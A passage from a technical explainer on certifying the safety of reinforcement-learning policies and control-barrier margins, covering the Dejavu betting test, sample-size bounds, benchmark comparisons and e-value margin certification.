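When a candidate passes, Dejavu transfers that test's error level to the next baseline's tests. This doesn't increase the total risk. If the promoted policy is safe, the test made no false promotion, so its share of the error budget is still available. If the policy is unsafe, the guarantee has already failed, and the error budget already includes that failure.

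After a long series of promotions, the level approaches about 65% of the budget instead of zero. With a budget of 7.5% and fifty promotions in a row, the next test needs about 70% less data than it would with only its own share, assuming equal slack.

In their experiments, Tangri and Calliess allow a 2.5% chance of error in certifying the first policy and a 7.5% chance of error across all later tests. The theorem guarantees, with probability at least 90%, that no policy ever deployed has an expected cost above the limit. A policy that meets this limit can still violate the safety constraint in individual runs.

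### What the guarantee assumes

The first baseline must be safe. The operator can check this with the same kind of bound, using the baseline's own runs without weights.

The operator also cannot use the current baseline's log to train or choose candidates. This rules out correcting the simulator with that log and then testing the new candidate on the same log. After the next promotion, Dejavu starts a new log and the old one becomes available for training.

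The runs must be independent, start from states drawn from one fixed distribution, and follow dynamics that never change. If the pump wears out, even a correctly certified baseline may become unsafe. Tangri and Calliess don't cover changing dynamics or systems that run without resets, and leave both to future work.

Finally, the theorem assumes that the product of the weights never exceeds ρ_max. If it does, clipping lowers the estimated cost and can let an unsafe candidate pass. More data doesn't remove this bias. An operator can detect the problem by averaging the clipped weights, because this average, called the retained mass, is 1 if clipping never occurs.

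In the experiments, the retained mass averaged 0.80, 0.92 and 0.98 on the three tasks, so clipping occurred and the theorem's guarantee did not strictly apply. If every step lost 20% of the mass, the average loss on the first task, the bias could be as large as 20, compared with a cost limit of 5. The actual bound is smaller because early steps lose less mass and count more, and the bias reaches it only if the clipped runs have the maximum cost throughout.

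### How much data slack saves

The number of runs needed depends mainly on the candidate's slack. Let s be the slack after the allowance for later costs, σ the standard deviation of X, R its range and Γ the range minus the net cost limit. Tangri and Calliess prove that the expected number of runs before promotion is at least

2 ln(1/α) · max{ (1 + σ²/s²)/κ, Γ/s }, where κ = (R + Γ)/(2Γ).

With the best fixed bet in their analysis, it is at most

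4(ln(1/α) + ln κ) · max{ 1 + σ²/s², Γ/s }.

For a range of 10, a net limit of 2, a standard deviation of 1 and α = 0.01, we get Γ = 8 and κ = 1.125. The bounds are then:

| Candidate's slack | Lower bound on expected runs | Upper bound with the fixed bet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74 | 151 |
| 0.5 | 147 | 302 |
| 0.1 | 827 | 1,908 |
| 0.05 | 3,283 | 7,576 |

When slack is large, the range of X determines how many runs are needed, and halving the slack doubles that number. When slack is small, the variance determines it, and halving the slack roughly quadruples the number. Demanding more confidence has a smaller effect, since lowering α from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the lower bound on the number of runs by only half.

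The upper bound is for the fixed bet, which depends on a slack and variance that the operator doesn't know. Dejavu instead adjusts its bets as data arrive, and only the lower bound applies to it.

Testing a candidate policy takes more data when the simulator underestimates costs. A candidate trained up to the cost limit in such a simulator has no slack on the real system, so no amount of data can properly certify it. Training with a stricter limit can restore some slack, but the accumulation bound is usually too loose to show how much.

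The range is often much larger than in this example. With γ = 0.99, long runs and the clip of about 2.7 from the experiments, the range is about 272. For a cost limit of 5 and the first test's error level of about 0.019, a candidate with a slack of 1 would need at least 2,100 runs on average, but the budget for one test on that task was 1,024. Dejavu keeps the log after a refusal, so a later candidate can pass with more data.

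### The benchmark

Tangri and Calliess compared four methods on three tasks, with 20 random seeds each. In the first task, a two-legged robot had to run fast without exceeding 3.21 m/s. In the second, a robot had to reach a goal without entering hazard regions. In the third, an agent had to cross a small grid while avoiding icy tiles. The "real" system in each task was a second simulator with less favourable dynamics than the one used for training.

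Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which learns directly on the real system and is designed to limit the cost increase at each update, earned the highest reward but often deployed policies that exceeded the cost limit. High-confidence policy improvement stayed safe but barely improved on the initial policy, and SPiDR also stayed safe. Dejavu met its lifetime safety target in all three tasks and earned more reward than the other two safe methods.

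The comparison with high-confidence policy improvement doesn't isolate the effect of Dejavu's test. Dejavu trained each candidate on about four million simulated steps, whereas the older method used one CPO step on a fifth of its real data. The older method's guarantee was also weaker. It used an error level of 7.5% for each test, and the amount of data it used implies about 30 tests, so the error levels add up to more than 100%.

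SPiDR used no real data in the main comparison, but Tangri and Calliess tuned its penalty with trial deployments on the "real" system for each task. Dejavu didn't need this tuning, but on the running task it used an average of 9.6 million steps of real data, or about 9,600 runs. At 50 decisions per second, collecting that data would take about 53 hours. A machine that already runs its baseline every day could collect it without extra risk, but a person would have to reset a laboratory robot about 9,600 times if it needed a reset after each run.

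### Certifying a margin while the controller runs

A similar betting argument can certify the margin in a safety filter. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2026) uses a control barrier function h and a model that predicts the next state. The filter permits an action only if the predicted value of h, minus a margin c, satisfies the barrier condition. The barrier loss is the amount by which the real value of h falls below the prediction. If the loss is no larger than c, the real system also satisfies the condition.

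In the tank, h = 1 − x and the barrier loss is the size of an upward push. If pushes never exceed 0.1, a margin of 0.1 always works. The operator may want to use data to find out whether a smaller margin is usually enough.

The method starts with a conservative margin that is known to cover every loss, then tests several smaller ones as the system runs. For each smaller margin, the hypothesis is that the next loss exceeds it with probability at least α at every step. The method measures evidence against this hypothesis with an e-value, a number calculated from the data that averages at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. The e-value starts at 1, and every step multiplies it by 1 + λα if the loss stays within the margin and by 1 − λ(1 − α) if it doesn't.

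With α = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, these factors are 1.05 and 0.55. Certifying a margin with an error probability δ of 5% requires an e-value of 20, which takes 62 steps if there are no exceedances. Each exceedance cancels the gain from about 12 steps without one. If the tank's pushes are spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1, they exceed 0.09 on 5% of steps, so the test should certify a margin of 0.09 after about 185 steps on average.

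Certifying a very low exceedance rate takes far longer. Even with the largest permitted λ, where one exceedance reduces the e-value to zero, the method needs about 300,000 steps without an exceedance for α = 0.001% and an error probability of 5%, as many as failure-free testing would need.

### From past evidence to the next action

The argument uses the probability of an exceedance given everything that has happened so far, so the steps needn't be independent. The filter can change its margin, and the disturbance can depend on earlier events. But a certificate only establishes that the risk was below α at some point during the test. In an example with simulated stock losses, Trakas and colleagues certified a margin after 725 days, and its risk later rose above the limit again.

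To use a certified margin, the operator needs a known bound on how much changes in the state, the action and the disturbance distribution could have increased the risk since the test. If α plus this bound is at most a chosen risk limit, the filter may use the certified margin. Otherwise it returns to the conservative margin. New tests start regularly so that certificates don't become too old.

The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the risk of an exceedance stays within the limit at every step. Trakas and colleagues tested this on a simulated wheeled robot in a maze, with a risk limit of 30%, α = 25% and δ = 20%. Their best variant reduced the average margin by 48% and the average mission time from 54.4 to 51.3 seconds. The estimated risk did not exceed the limit in any of 200 runs. A method that controls only the average frequency of exceedances had nearly the same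 margin and mission time, but its risk exceeded the limit at some point in 65.5% of runs.

However, the best variant relied on detailed knowledge of the obstacles and of how the disturbance could change. With a simpler, uniform bound on the increase in risk, the average margin fell by only 3%. The smaller margins also led the robot to violate the barrier condition on 7.4% of steps, compared with none under the conservative margin. A violation means that h fell too quickly, which does not necessarily cause a collision.

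A 30% risk at each step is also too high to guarantee a safe mission. Trakas and colleagues bound the risk over a whole run by δ + 1 − (1 − 0.3)^n, where n is the number of steps after the earliest possible certificate. With δ = 20%, this bound exceeds 1 after five steps. A useful guarantee for a long run needs a much lower risk limit and correspondingly more data.

### Different certificates for different decisions

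Dejavu certifies the expected cost of a complete policy before that policy runs. It needs no model of the real dynamics and no bound on the disturbance, but the runs must be independent, the baseline must randomise its actions and the candidate policy must stay close to the baseline. The e-value method certifies a margin while the system is running. The controller behind the filter can be any policy, including one that is still learning, but the method needs a predictive model, a valid barrier function, a conservative margin that always works and a bound on how fast the risk can increase.

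An operator could combine the filter with Dejavu. If the baseline and the candidate run behind the same filter, the operator can treat the filter as part of the machine and calculate Dejavu's weights from the actions the policies propose. The operator would then have to keep the filter's margin fixed while collecting runs for Dejavu, because changing it changes how the machine responds to a proposed action.
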